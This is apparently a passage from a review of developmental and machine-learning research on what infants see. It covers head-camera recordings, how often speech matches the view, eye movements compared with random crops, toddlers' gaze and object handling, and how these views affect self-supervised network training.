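What children see also shifts from many faces to many hands as they grow. *From faces to hands* (Fausey, Jayaraman and Smith, 2016) found this shift in a sample of 143 hours of head-camera video from 34 infants between one month and two years old. According to *A Developmental Approach to Machine Learning?* (2017), faces are in view for more than 15 minutes of every hour before the age of three months, usually less than two feet away and with both eyes showing. Around the first birthday, they are in view for about 6 minutes of every hour. People are still in view just as much, but now the child sees their hands, which are touching an object in over 85% of the frames where they appear.

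*What have we learned about infant visual attention* (2025) connects this shift to posture. Adults hold young infants close, so faces fill the view, and infants who can control their heads and move about see more of what people are doing. A child's physical development therefore changes the training data without anyone planning a curriculum. In the early months, a learner that represents whatever persists would get good evidence about a few faces, and in the second year, about objects in use. Toddlers also get close views of the things they hold.

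The number of minutes probably depends on how a family lives. The 22 infants in *The Faces in Infant-Perspective Scenes Change over the First Year of Life* (2015), a related study, came from middle-class families in one Indiana county, and none regularly attended group daycare.

### How this differs from photographs

People choose what to photograph, centre it in the frame and delete blurred pictures. Clerkin and colleagues point out that photographers' visual and cognitive systems therefore influence what their photographs contain. Nobody makes these choices for a camera worn on a child's head, which keeps recording when the child turns away from a cup, tips it over or crawls under the table.

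Clerkin and colleagues' frames contained a median of eight kinds of object. This is probably an underestimate, because each coder could name only five objects and had to list those in the foreground first. One crop of a high-chair tray could easily show a spoon and another a sleeve, whereas two crops of a typical ImageNet picture show parts of the same object.

Blur and awkward framing add to the difficulty. Long and colleagues picked 353 BabyView frames in which to mark the positions of people's joints, but 20 were too blurred to use. They then tested software that finds joints automatically. One program's average precision fell from 0.72 on COCO's photographs to 0.59 on the children's frames, but the largest program scored 0.79 on both. So the children's views are harder for many systems built on photographs, but not for all of them. The camera also causes some of the blur. When a child's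 head turns, the eyes can turn the other way to hold the image steady, but a camera on the forehead can't.

Having more images doesn't make up for the lack of selection. At five frames a second, SAYCam yields about 8.5 million images, roughly six times as many as ImageNet's training set, but they come from the daily lives of only three children.

Clerkin and colleagues cite large collections of photographed scenes in which, as in infants' visual experience, a few kinds of object are very common and most are rare. That experience differs more sharply from training sets assembled category by category so that rare objects are well represented too.

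### How often words match the view

Words could help a child group different objects together, which views of a single object can't do. If a parent says "cup" about a blue mug today and a plastic beaker tomorrow, the child has a reason to group them despite never having seen them together. The simplest version of this idea requires the child to see the cup at about the time they hear the word.

In *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how often the speech young children hear matches what they see. They used BabyView recordings from 19 children in English-speaking families, with 325 hours of speech. They transcribed the speech with software and compared each utterance with the video frames recorded during it, using CLIP, a network trained to give pictures and their captions similar vectors. An utterance's score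 was its highest cosine similarity with any of those frames. Following earlier work, they counted a score of at least 0.24 as a close match.

To check the scores, they asked 80 people to pick which of four frames went with an utterance, or which of four utterances went with a frame. People chose correctly more often when CLIP's score was higher. At a score of 0.25, they were right about half the time, compared with a quarter by guessing, so the threshold is not especially strict.

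Even so, only 12.64% of utterances passed it. The rate was near 16% in some families and near 8% in others. Typical matches were remarks such as "There's your green chair", while many of the other utterances were about absent things or were adults talking to each other. Captioned photo collections such as COCO are very different because people wrote the captions to describe the pictures.

The true figure could be higher or lower. CLIP sometimes gave a high score when the setting fitted but the object was missing, as when a parent in a kitchen offered to fetch a fork. It also gave low scores to some pairs that people matched correctly, and it processed only the central part of each frame. The transcripts had about 35 word errors for every 100 words, and the method misses cases where a parent names a toy two seconds before the child turns to it. Tan and colleagues suspect that a wider time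 window would recover some of these matches. Even with these problems, everyday speech is unlikely to work like captions, and a child who learns from it must cope with many utterances that don't describe the scene.

### What the camera misses

A camera has one lens, so it loses the depth that a child gets from comparing the images in two eyes. It also can't record how heavy a cup is, how its rim feels, or what the child was trying to do. BabyView's sensors record that the head turned left, but the child may have been looking for the cat, or a parent may have shifted her to the other hip. The child knows which movements she intended, and that knowledge could matter a great deal to a learner that has to predict what it will see next.

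The camera also records where the head points, which is only a rough guide to where the eyes look. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025) cites eye-tracking studies in which 80% of children's gaze fell within 20 degrees of the centre of the head camera's image. Clerkin and colleagues add that head and eyes usually line up within half a second when people look around actively. The camera can therefore show roughly which part of a room a child faced. But central vision, which picks up fine detail, covers only a few degrees. If we treat it as a circle four degrees across, the region within 20 degrees of the centre has a hundred times the area, and on a crowded table it could contain all eight objects.

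The camera records those eight objects about equally sharply, but the child saw perhaps one of them in detail and the others much less clearly. A young infant's eyesight would have blurred even that one. A network trained on whole frames therefore gets much detail that the child never saw, and no indication of which object she was looking at.

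## Do eye movements supply the views that artificial crops imitate?

The eye sees fine detail only in central vision, partly because receptors are densest at the centre of the retina. The brain preserves this imbalance. Blauch (2025) describes the cortical magnification factor as the extent of visual cortex that corresponds to a fixed extent of the visual field. This factor falls sharply with distance from the point of gaze, so a cup at the centre of gaze takes up far more of the visual cortex than the same cup seen out of the corner of the eye.

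To see everything on a crowded table in detail, a child has to look at one thing after another. People make about three saccades a second, and each one brings a different part of the scene into central vision.

A random crop similarly picks out one part of a picture and enlarges it. In *On the use of Cortical Magnification and Saccades as Biological Proxies*, Wang, Mayo and colleagues (2021) proposed that saccades and cortical magnification might together do for the brain what random cropping does for SimCLR. Each saccade changes the image that reaches the brain while the scene stays the same. A learner that represented successive glances similarly would learn to recognise what is there from whichever part it saw.

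The proposal bears on whether human-like experience is enough to produce human-like concepts. Most of the successful networks described so far relied on artificial crops, which children do not receive. If children's eye movements have the same effect, a model of their learning does not need the crops.

### Replacing crops with glances

Wang and colleagues tested the idea on still photographs. They removed the random crops from SimCLR and trained it on 100,000 unlabelled pictures from the STL-10 dataset. For each picture, the program chose two points at random and made a view around each, as if an eye had looked first at one and then at the other. The researchers tried two ways of making the views.

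In one version, the picture stayed in place and became blurrier with distance from the chosen point. After training, a linear probe sorted new pictures into ten categories with 37% to 39% accuracy, no better than the 39% for an untrained network. Both views had the same things in the same places, which made the training task too easy. The network could match the views perfectly by local details, without learning anything about objects.

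The other version imitated cortical magnification, enlarging the area around the chosen point and compressing the surroundings. A pixel at distance $r$ from the centre of the new view takes its content from a distance $e(r)$ from the chosen point in the picture, where

$$e(r) = \frac{1}{C}\begin{cases} r & r < r_{\text{fov}} \\[4pt] \dfrac{(r+K)^2}{2(r_{\text{fov}}+K)} + \dfrac{r_{\text{fov}}-K}{2} & r \ge r_{\text{fov}} \end{cases}$$

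The scale is constant within the radius $r_{\text{fov}}$, and this area represents the centre of the retina. Beyond it, a step outwards at radius $r$ covers $(r+K)/(r_{\text{fov}}+K)$ times as much of the picture as a step at the centre. A large $K$ gives a nearly flat image, and a small or negative $K$ gives a strong fisheye effect. The constant $C$ sets the overall zoom.

The probe's accuracy was 79.65% with these views and 79.72% with random crops. Each figure is the average of twelve training runs, and the difference is well within the variation between runs.

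So simulated glances can replace crops on this test, but the eye's uneven sampling may contribute little to this result. Wang and colleagues also fitted their formula to published measurements of the human visual cortex and found that $K$ was about minus half of $r_{\text{fov}}$. With that proportion, a step at twice the central radius covers three times as much of the picture as a step at the centre. In the comparison with random crops, they used a much flatter setting, where it covers 1.6 times as much. A setting with the human proportion reached only 74.4% accuracy, while the flattest settings came close to 80%. They suggest, plausibly, that the distortion lowered accuracy because the test pictures were not distorted.

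The amount of the picture in each view mattered more consistently. Accuracy was highest when a view covered between 5% and 35% of the picture, and it dropped to 72.6% when views could cover all of it. Wang and colleagues reason that small views overlap little, which keeps the matching task hard, although very small ones may show only a patch of fur. But a mildly distorted view of that size is nearly the same as a crop. The experiment shows that SimCLR still works with the distortion, but gives no evidence that the distortion helps.

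Where the simulated eye looked also made little difference. Wang and colleagues used a program that predicts which parts of a picture attract people's gaze, and centred the random crops there more often. This raised accuracy by 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points. When nearly all the crops fell on the most eye-catching spot, accuracy declined because the two views became too similar.

The program still applied the other augmentations throughout, mirroring the views, recolouring them and turning some of them grey, so the experiment doesn't show what would replace recolouring in a child's experience. It also used photographs that tend to show one main object, which Purushwalkam and Gupta identified as an advantage of ImageNet. In an everyday scene such as a kitchen table, successive glances may land on different objects.

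### What the eye does between saccades

Wang and colleagues' simulated eye stays still between jumps, whereas a real eye makes fixational movements, which include tiny jumps and a slow, irregular motion called drift. *Vision toolkit part 1* (2025), a review of eye-tracking research, reports that drift typically shifts the image on the retina by about 0.13 degrees, at less than half a degree per second. Receptors at the centre of the retina are so close together that fixational movements, though small, carry the image across tens of them, according to Ahissar and Arieli's *Seeing via Miniature Eye Movements* (2012).

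These movements help keep the world visible. When researchers hold an image still on the retina, it tends to fade, and retinal neurons respond most strongly to changes in light (Rucci and colleagues, 2025, *The visual system does not operate like a camera*). Rucci and Victor (2015), in *The Unsteady Eye*, argue that the movements are also a stage in visual processing. Drift turns differences across space into changes over time, and does so more strongly for fine detail than for coarse structure.

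Any image is a sum of striped patterns, some broad and some fine. Let $f$ be a pattern's number of light-dark cycles per degree of visual angle, and let $a$ be its amplitude, or how far it departs from the average brightness. In natural images, the power $a^2$ falls roughly as $1/f^2$, so a pattern with ten cycles per degree has about a hundredth of the power of a pattern with one. Large patches of light and shade therefore contribute most of the power, while the edges that define a cup's handle contribute relatively little.

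Now suppose the eye moves by a small angle δ at right angles to the stripes. The light at each receptor changes, and the changes across the retina form another striped pattern, with squared amplitude

$$4a^2 \sin^2(\pi f \delta) \;\approx\; (2\pi f\delta)^2\, a^2 \quad \text{when } f\delta \text{ is small.}$$

This grows with $f^2$, because a small movement makes little difference when the stripes are broad but can carry a receptor from light to dark when they are narrow. Since $a^2$ falls as $1/f^2$, the two effects cancel, and coarse and fine patterns produce changes of about equal strength.

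For example, an eye that drifts at half a degree per second moves 0.01 degrees in a fiftieth of a second. If a pattern with one cycle per degree has a power of 1 and a pattern with ten cycles per degree has a power of 0.01, this movement produces changes with powers of 0.0039 and 0.0038. A saccade of several degrees carries each receptor to an essentially unrelated point of either pattern. The change then averages twice the pattern's power, so it is a hundred times stronger for the coarse pattern than for the fine one. Real drift is closer to a random walk than to a steady slide, and a saccade sweeps across the scene instead of jumping instantly, but the contrast between small and large movements remains.

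*Temporal Encoding of Spatial Information during Active Visual Fixation* (Kuang, Poletti and colleagues, 2012) reported this equalising effect for people's actual eye movements over natural scenes, within the range of detail that retinal cells are most sensitive to.

Researchers dispute whether the brain uses drift. In *Seeing on the fly* (2025), Gur argues that no study has shown a benefit from drift during normal looking. He says the experiments tested people for much longer than the 200 milliseconds or so that drift usually lasts between saccades. Rucci and colleagues reply that pauses between saccades vary widely in length, and that even short ones leave enough time for drift to help. Drift could also make fine vision harder. *Fixational drift is driven by diffusive dynamics in central neural circuitry* (2022) explains that if the brain averaged noisy signals over time, the motion would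 smear small features.

Whoever is right, the dispute is about how the eye encodes detail and is not yet evidence about concepts. Drift gives a learner pairs of views that differ by a fraction of a degree. These views may help it register the edge of a cup's handle, but they don't include the far side of the cup.

Head-camera studies can't answer this question either, because one pixel in the recordings described next covers about 0.11 degrees, so a typical drift would move the image by about one pixel. Those studies examine where people look and for how long.

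### Following a toddler's gaze

*Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning* (Yu, Aubret and colleagues, 2024) tested whether real gaze gives a learner useful views. It used recordings of 38 toddlers, aged 12 to 24 months, who each played with a caregiver and the same 24 toys. Toddlers and caregivers wore head cameras with eye trackers. The toddlers' sessions lasted 4 to 16 minutes.

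Yu and colleagues cut a square patch, 14 degrees on each side, from every frame around the point where the toddler was looking. They trained networks to give similar representations to patches from successive frames, a thirtieth of a second apart. The method comes from *Contrastive Learning Through Time*, and they describe adding no artificial recolouring or random cropping. Their study is therefore the closest in this section to learning from natural views alone.

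For comparison, they trained other networks on patches from a fixed place in each toddler's frames, or from a random place that changed with every frame. They put the fixed patch at the toddler's average gaze position, because the camera often pointed slightly away from where the eyes naturally rest. It shows what a child would see who moved her head but not her eyes. Then they fitted a linear probe to name the toy in new images from other pairs of players, using images in which the toddler was looking at a toy. They repeated everything with smaller and larger patches. These are the accuracies for the toddlers' recordings:

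| Position of the patch | 7° wide | 14° wide | 27° wide | 54° wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the toddler looked | 83.1% | 86.3% | 82.8% | 80.5% |
| Fixed at the average gaze position | 82.2% | 83.8% | 81.5% | 78.4% |
| Random in every frame | 70.1% | 73.6% | 69.4% | 58.9% |

A network trained on 14-degree patches that followed the toddler's gaze scored 7.9 points higher than one trained on nearly the whole frame without eye-tracking. Narrowing a fixed patch from 54 to 14 degrees added 5.4 of those points, and following the eyes added the other 2.5. Toddlers often turn their heads towards what interests them, so a small fixed patch in the right part of the frame already contains much of what they are looking at.

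The best patch, at 14 degrees, is also much larger than the few degrees that the eye sees in fine detail. Yu and colleagues suspect that it did best because a patch of that size tends to contain a whole toy and little background. A cup eight centimetres wide, held 30 centimetres from the face, spans about 15 degrees. The result may therefore depend more on the size of toys at arm's length than on the anatomy of the retina.

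Random gaze is the most informative comparison for testing whether saccades act as crops. Two neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so taking a random patch from each is much like taking two random crops from one photograph. Such pairs worked very well on Wang and colleagues' photographs, but here they gave the worst result. A 14-degree patch covers only about 5% of the frame. By a rough calculation, about three quarters of the pairs would not overlap, so one patch might show a toy turtle and the other carpet.

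Lack of overlap can't fully explain why random patches led to lower accuracy than a fixed patch. In most of the recordings, two random patches 54 degrees wide always share at least two thirds of their content, yet accuracy with them was still almost 20 points lower. Even so, the comparison suggests that random crops work partly because they are taken from photographs that someone has already centred on an object.

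Accuracy also depended on the time between the paired frames. With toddlers' views, it peaked when the frames were up to 1.5 seconds apart. With adults' views, any gap longer than a thirtieth of a second lowered accuracy. Yu and colleagues found the same pattern with fixed patches, so eye movements alone can't explain it. Whatever kept the toddlers' views stable for longer also affected what was in front of their heads.

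Long looks at held objects probably help networks learn to recognise toys. For the adults and for the 28 toddlers whose look lengths the researchers could measure, networks trained on recordings with longer looks at one object recognised toys better. The total time spent looking at toys was only weakly related to accuracy. Toddlers also looked at toys in their hands for longer at a time than adults did, but the two groups didn't differ reliably in the length of single fixations or of looks at toys they weren't holding. The link between longer looks and better recognition is a correlation across recordings, and a child who holds a toy for a long time may also bring it closer or turn it more, which could explain the better recognition.

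The advantage of toddlers over adults is small, at 86.3% against 85.1% with the standard patch. The gap narrowed when the researchers repeated images of the rarer toys to even out how often each toy appeared.

These scores measure recognition of 24 particular toys, which is different from having a concept of turtles or cars. The networks also started untrained, while the youngest toddler already had a year of experience. The experiment supports the claim that human-like gaze helps a learner recognise an object from different sides, but it doesn't test how the learner groups objects it has never seen.

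### Adding magnification

In a follow-up, *Simulated Cortical Magnification Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning* (Yu, Aubret and colleagues, 2025) applied Wang and colleagues' magnification formula to the toddlers' patches and to CORe50's videos of objects. Wang and colleagues had used magnification to make two views of one picture differ. Yu and colleagues instead applied it to both frames of a pair, centred on the toddler's gaze or, in CORe50, on the middle of the image. This changed how much of each view the object filled.

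On the toddlers' recordings, it made almost no difference. With SimCLR, accuracy rose from 86.3% to 86.9% in a smaller network and fell from 87.2% to 87.1% in a larger one. On CORe50, accuracy rose by between 2.5 and just over 3 percentage points. Yu and colleagues found statistically significant improvements only for the smaller network. They ran each condition three times, and on the toddlers' recordings the variation between runs was larger than the gain, so the significance tests there deserve little weight. Blur towards the edges, without magnification, helped slightly on CORe50 and gave mixed results on the toddlers' recordings.

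Yu and colleagues then tested pictures of the toys on a black background. Magnification still helped by about a point, even though there was no background to suppress. They conclude that part of the benefit comes from making objects look larger. This would also explain why magnification helped more on CORe50, where objects look smaller. Networks that learned from labels improved as well, so the advantage isn't specific to learning from the stream of views alone.

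### Gaze in 3,670 hours of video

Twenty-four toys are too few to show how gaze affects the learning of categories. *Temporal Slowness in Central Vision Drives Semantic Object Learning* (Schaumlöffel, Aubret and colleagues, 2026) used Ego4D, a large collection of first-person video from adults. Only 45 hours of the video include gaze measurements, so the researchers used a program trained on those hours to predict where the wearer was looking in the rest. They cropped each 540-by-540-pixel frame to a 224-by-224-pixel square around that point, then trained networks on pairs of squares taken up to a few seconds apart.

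Predicted gaze seems good enough for training the networks. Networks trained on measured gaze scored 0.5 to 1.8 points higher than networks trained on similar amounts of video with predicted gaze, a difference close to the variation between samples of video.

The baseline network learned from whole frames and never paired different moments. Schaumlöffel and colleagues compared the two approaches in three network designs: ResNet-50, which builds up features from small neighbourhoods of the image; ViT-B/16, which can relate distant parts of the image from the start; and ConvNeXt-B, a newer relative of ResNet. They fitted linear probes for several kinds of recognition. "Fine-grained" tests ask for distinctions such as one model of car from another, and "individual objects" means recognising the same object in a new position or setting. Each cell gives the average accuracy of the baseline, then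 of the network trained on gaze and time:

| Test | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | 45.7% → 46.9% | 47.7% → 48.2% | 34.3% → 43.0% |
| Fine-grained | 33.8% → 38.4% | 50.6% → 51.6% | 28.4% → 46.1% |
| Individual objects | 59.0% → 67.0% | 65.4% → 68.6% | 50.2% → 64.0% |
| Scenes | 43.0% → 43.0% | 44.5% → 39.8% | 39.6% → 41.3% |

The clearest gains are in recognising individual objects. On ImageNet's thousand categories, the change was only 0.1 points for ResNet and 0.4 for ViT, and most of ResNet's average gain on categories came from one dataset of very small images. ViT became clearly worse at recognising scenes, which makes sense if the crops removed most of each scene. ConvNeXt gained much more than the others, but its baseline was far weaker on categories, so it had more room to improve.

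These comparisons change two things at once. Results that Schaumlöffel and colleagues give separately for ResNet make it possible to take them apart:

| Views that ResNet-50 learned from | Categories | Fine-grained | Individual objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole frame, one moment | 45.7% | 33.8% | 59.0% |
| Whole frame, up to 3 seconds apart | 46.3% | 33.8% | 64.7% |
| Gaze crop, one moment | 46.0% | 34.9% | 57.9% |
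| Centre crop, up to 3 seconds apart | 46.6% | 37.8% | 62.8% |
| Gaze crop, up to 3 seconds apart | 46.9% | 38.4% | 67.0% |

For individual objects, pairing over time accounted for most of the improvement, and cropping around the gaze without pairing made the network slightly worse. Fine-grained recognition needed both. Pairing whole frames over time added nothing and cropping alone added about one point, but together they added 4.6 points.

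Cropping around the gaze instead of the centre added 4.2 points for individual objects and less than one for the other two tests. ViT gained about one point on individual objects and almost nothing on the other tests. A head camera already points roughly where its wearer looks, as it did in the toddlers' recordings, so following the gaze adds only a little. Crops chosen by a standard program that picks out visually striking spots did worse than crops around the predicted gaze on all three tests, which suggests that people's choice of where to look contributes something beyond a preference for bright or contrasting things.

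In an earlier version of the study, *Human Gaze Boosts Object-Centered Representation Learning*, Schaumlöffel, Roig and colleagues (2025) explain that their program cut out the square around the gaze and then applied the usual augmentations, including another random crop and resize within that square. Because the networks were always trained with artificial crops, the results show that gaze and time can improve on a pipeline that already has crops, but not whether gaze could replace them.

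Schaumlöffel and colleagues also tested whether the networks represented objects as similar if they tend to occur together, as kitchen items do. They used CKA to compare the networks' representations with statistics on which objects share a photograph in COCO. For ViT, alignment was 0.406 for gaze crops from a single moment, 0.453 for the baseline, 0.481 for gaze crops paired over time, and 0.487 for whole frames paired over time. Pairing gaze crops over time seems to restore some of the context that a narrow view removes, because the wearer looks at one thing in the kitchen and then at another.

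The network still lacked some obvious associations. It represented pizza and refrigerators as related, but not cups and forks. Because the comparison is with photographs, it doesn't show whether people would judge the same objects to be similar.

### Jumping or holding still

Schaumlöffel and colleagues trained a network only on pairs of frames between which the predicted gaze had never moved faster than a set limit, which ranged from 5 to 45 pixels per fifth of a second. The network did better on categories, fine-grained distinctions and individual objects than it did with no limit. If saccades were valuable because they supply varied crops, removing the pairs that cross them should have made the network do worse. The researchers suggest that the brain might likewise learn less from what it sees during a saccade. Experiments that swap objects in mid-saccade, covered later with the animal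 studies, test more directly whether brains link the views on either side.

The result counts against the simplest version of the idea that saccades serve as natural random crops. However, the video had only five frames per second and a saccade lasts tens of milliseconds, so the limit removed large changes in where the wearer was looking but could not isolate saccades. It also brought the paired frames closer together in time. On the category test, a limit of one second between frames was better than three (47.6% against 46.9%), so shorter gaps may explain some of the improvement. They can't easily explain the gain on the other two tests, where three seconds was better than one.

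A fast change in gaze often means that the wearer has turned to something else. Pairing the views from before and after such a turn teaches a network to treat two different objects as alike, as happens in the example with the room, the object and the pose when gaze jumps at random. But a saccade can also stay on one object, as when gaze moves from the rim of a cup to its handle. The best gap between paired frames in the toddlers' recordings was 1.5 seconds, which spans four or five saccades at a rate of three a second. Many of the useful pairs must therefore have crossed saccades, presumably while the child kept looking at the same toy.

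The evidence so far favours long looks over frequent jumps, though a long look can include many small jumps within one object. Saccades still select what a child sees in detail, which she could otherwise change only by turning her head. No study here has compared pairs of views from before and after a saccade within one object with pairs from a single steady fixation, so it is unknown how much a learner gains from the small jumps themselves. When a toddler takes a long look at a toy she is holding, much of the change in view may come from her hands, which can turn the toy to show sides that no eye movement could reveal.

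## What does handling objects add to looking at them?

A toddler holding a toy controls how close it is and which side faces her, as well as where she looks. According to *A Developmental Approach to Machine Learning?*, head cameras on infants of 8 to 10 months often record cluttered scenes. After the first birthday, the scenes are still often cluttered, but one object also dominates the view for sustained periods.

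*Toddler-Inspired Visual Object Learning* (Bambach, Crandall and colleagues, 2018) measured how large toys appeared to 26 toddlers and their parents. Each toddler, aged 15 to 24 months, played with a parent and 24 toys scattered on the floor while both wore head cameras with eye trackers. A toy usually covered less than 10% of the camera's view when a parent looked at it, but often more than 20% when a toddler did. Toddlers have shorter arms, are closer to the floor, and may bring toys nearer to their faces. Halving the distance to a toy roughly quadruples the area it covers, and a toy that covers more of the view hides more of the room behind it. In the earlier example with the room, the object and the pose, hiding the room led the learner to represent the object.

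### Why turning an object helps

Training a network to match crops of the same photograph does not directly teach it to represent the front and back of a cup in the same way, because the crops never show the far side. The network may still represent some different views similarly, because the two sides share a colour and a material.

Turning the cup by hand provides that reason in small steps. After a 15-degree turn, most of the surface that was visible is still in view, along with a narrow strip that was hidden. A learner that pairs the two views makes their representations more alike. The next turn reveals another strip, and the learner pairs that view with the one before it. After twelve turns, a chain of pairs connects the front to the back, even though those two views may share no visible surface.

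However, the chain can be weak. If training gives neighbouring views a cosine similarity of 0.99, their vectors are about 8 degrees apart. Over twelve steps, these angles can add up to 97 degrees, so the front and back could have a similarity of −0.13, no higher than that of two unrelated objects. If neighbouring views reach 0.999, the angles add up to at most 31 degrees, and the similarity of front and back is at least 0.86. Larger turns between paired views also help. With pairs a quarter turn apart, two steps connect the front to the back, so if each step has a similarity of 0.99, the overall similarity is at least 0.96.

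This may partly explain why faster rotation improved category recognition in the simulations by Aubret and colleagues. They also tested whether turning toys teaches a network about three-dimensional shape. Using grey toys, they trained separate classifiers that each saw toys from only one direction, then combined the answers from six directions by majority vote. Voting greatly improved accuracy for a network trained on augmentations alone, but not for one that had also learned from turning toys. They conclude that the second network could infer from one view much of the shape that the first needed several views to recover. In this test, the toys turned by a random angle of up to 360 degrees between views. A toddler turns a toy more gradually, so her successive views would connect its opposite sides less directly.

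### Which sides children show themselves

In *Early biases and developmental changes in self-generated object views*, Pereira, James and colleagues (2010) gave 54 children aged 12 to 36 months eight objects each, one at a time and in a random starting orientation. Seventeen adults did the same task. The researchers took one frame per second from a camera on the child's forehead and kept the frames in which the child was holding and looking at the object. They then rotated a computer model of the object until it matched each frame.

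A planar view shows one side of an object nearly straight on. If we imagine a box around the object, a view counts as planar when the line of sight is within 11.25 degrees of perpendicular to one of the box's six faces. If a child turned an object at random, 5.6% of the views would be planar and 33.1% would be three-quarter views, which show at least two sides at roughly 45 degrees. Planar views became more common with age and three-quarter views less common, and older children also held objects upright more often. The youngest children's views were much more scattered, with only hints of the same preferences.

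Adults also prefer planar views when they turn a real object, but earlier studies found that they prefer three-quarter views in pictures. A collection of photographs that people like could therefore show objects from different angles than a child sees while playing. This difference is separate from the difference between still and moving images.

The 2026 study by Pereira and colleagues, which reuses some of the 2010 data, used 3,664 images of four simple objects to examine how toddlers orient an object's longest axis when holding it. In 37% of images, compared with 17% for random rotations, the axis was within 10 degrees of perpendicular to the line of sight, so the child saw nearly its full length. The axis appeared within 10 degrees of horizontal in 20% of images and within 10 degrees of vertical in 15%, compared with about 11% for each by chance. Toddlers mostly rotated the objects around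 this axis while keeping it in full view.

That habit may help a learner connect the views, because the long axis stays in place while the visible sides change. But Pereira and colleagues did not test whether these views improve learning, and they used simple, symmetrical objects, for which the habit may be strongest. They found little change with age, which seems to conflict with the 2010 results. Both findings can be true, because a child can keep the long axis in full view from an early age and only later learn to pause when a flat side faces her.

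Ease of holding probably explains some of these preferences. Toddlers held the objects with two hands in 65% of the images coded for grip, and the long axis was fully in view more often with two hands than with one (40% against 32%). But ease of holding can't fully explain the preferences. Pereira and colleagues cite an experiment in which children's preferences became stronger when objects were placed inside transparent spheres, which are equally easy to hold in any orientation.

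### Training networks on toddlers' and parents' views

Bambach and colleagues tested whether toddlers' views are better for learning than parents' by training networks to name the 24 toys. They used about 258,000 frames in which a toddler was looking at a toy and 217,000 in which a parent was. They blurred the parts of each frame away from the point of gaze and cropped the frame to a width between 30 and 70 degrees. They then tested the networks on 3,072 clear photographs of the same toys, taken from 128 viewpoints against a black background.

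Networks trained on toddlers' views did significantly better at every crop width, with or without the blur. The researchers then used only the toddlers' data to test two possible explanations:

- **Size.** They split 10,000 frames into two equal sets. The toy covered 6.8% of the camera's view on average in one set and 19.6% in the other. Training on the larger toys gave significantly better accuracy. All images had the same number of pixels when they entered the network, so a larger toy appeared in finer detail.
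- **Variety.** They made one training set from images of each toy that looked alike, one from images that looked different, and a third by random selection, all of equal size. The varied images worked better than the similar ones, but the random selection worked best.

Both properties therefore affect learning, but the experiments don't show how much each contributes to the toddlers' advantage over their parents. To find out, the researchers would have to match the two groups' images on size, for example, and measure how much of the advantage remained. They also suggest that toddlers' mixture of similar and varied views may be optimal, but the random selection's success is weaker evidence for this than it seems. It beat two extreme selections, and the one chosen for unusual images may contain many in which a hand covers the toy or the automatic detector made a mistake.

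The networks had already learned from ImageNet's labelled photographs, and every training image came with the name of the toy. The study therefore measures how useful the images are to a learner that gets a lot of help, and Bambach and colleagues say they aren't modelling how children learn. Yu and colleagues trained networks from scratch without labels in their 2024 study of gaze, and toddlers' views were better than adults' views by only about one percentage point. The large toys in toddlers' views probably help in general, but how much seems to depend on the learner and the test.

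### Handling and later vocabulary

In *Self-generated variability in object images predicts vocabulary growth*, Slone, Smith and Yu (2019) asked whether infants who see more varied views of objects later learn more words. They recorded 22 infants aged 15 months, each playing with a parent and six unfamiliar objects for about six minutes. Parents filled in a standard checklist of the words their child could say, at 15 months and again at 21 months.

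For every frame in which the infant looked at an object, the researchers measured the direction in which its visible outline was longest. They sorted these directions into twelve equal ranges and calculated the entropy

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{12} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of frames in range *i*. Entropy is zero if the outline always points the same way and reaches its maximum of 3.58 if all twelve ranges are equally common. They calculated it separately for frames in which the infant was touching the object and frames in which the infant was not.

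Infants who created more varied views of objects through their own handling gained more words over the next six months, but the variety of views created by a parent's handling did not predict vocabulary growth.

This correlation could have several causes. An infant with better control of her hands may also be more attentive or ahead in other ways, any of which could help her learn words. Measuring vocabulary growth instead of size removes differences already present at 15 months, but not differences in how fast children develop. The sample is also small, and 18 of the 22 infants had entropies between 3.27 and 3.53 for objects in their hands. The result may therefore depend heavily on the other four, whose views were less varied.

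The difference between infants' own handling and their parents' is hard to interpret. Infants saw equally varied outlines whether or not they were touching the object (mean entropy 3.37 against 3.40), so if variety in the images were all that mattered, it should have predicted vocabulary growth in both cases. However, entropy differed less between infants when they weren't touching the object (standard deviation 0.13 against 0.23), and a narrower spread makes a real relationship harder to detect. If the difference is real, infants may gain something from handling that doesn't appear in the images, or handling may be a sign of some other advantage.

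### Knowing how the object moved

The images don't capture the child's knowledge of what her hands are doing. *Self-supervised visual learning from interactions with objects* (Aubret, Teulière and Triesch, 2024) describes a 1999 experiment by Harman, Humphrey and Goodale in which one group of people turned unfamiliar objects and another group watched recordings of the same views. The people who turned the objects later recognised them better. Knowing each movement may have helped them, but they could also choose when to see another side, while the viewers had to follow someone else's timing.

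Aubret and colleagues gave this kind of knowledge to a network. For each pair of images from one video clip, the network also received the action that connected them, meaning the object's rotation or the camera's movement around it. Training minimised

$$L\bigl(g(h_t),\, g(h_{t'})\bigr) + L\bigl(g_1(a),\, g_2(h_t, h_{t'})\bigr)$$

where $h_t$ and $h_{t'}$ are the representations of the two images, $a$ is the action, $L$ is a loss such as SimCLR's, and $g$, $g_1$ and $g_2$ are small extra networks. The first term makes the two views more alike, as in ordinary training on pairs. The second makes a vector computed from the action match a vector computed from both images. The network can only achieve this if its representations retain some information about which side of the object is in view.

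Information that differs between views can help determine an object's category. Aubret and colleagues point out that a cup's handle is out of sight when it faces away, so a network that represents all views of the cup identically may discard the handle, even though it may be the only thing that distinguishes the cup from a bowl.

They compared their method with several alternatives, always keeping the usual cropping and recolouring. One dataset simulated 3,574 toys turning through a full circle. Another, CO3D, contains about 19,000 videos in which a camera moves around objects from 51 categories. These are the accuracies of a linear probe for the categories of new objects, using VICReg, a training method that prevents collapse by keeping a network's outputs varied:

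| What the network learned from | Simulated toys | CO3D |
|---|---|---|
| Altered copies of one image | 69.8% | 78.2% |
| Neighbouring frames | 69.5% | 76.6% |
| Any two frames of a clip | 67.2% | 77.2% |
| Predicting the action from two frames | 68.5% | 79.8% |
| Predicting the later representation from the action | 66.9% | 76.7% |
| Two frames of a clip and a learned representation of the action | 70.8% | 80.6% |

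Pairing frames over time didn't help here unless the network also learned about the action, and even then the gain over pairing altered copies was modest. On CO3D, that gain grew from 2.4 to 5.0 points when the probe was trained on only one image of each object. This is closer to the situation of a child who hears an object's name while seeing it from one side.

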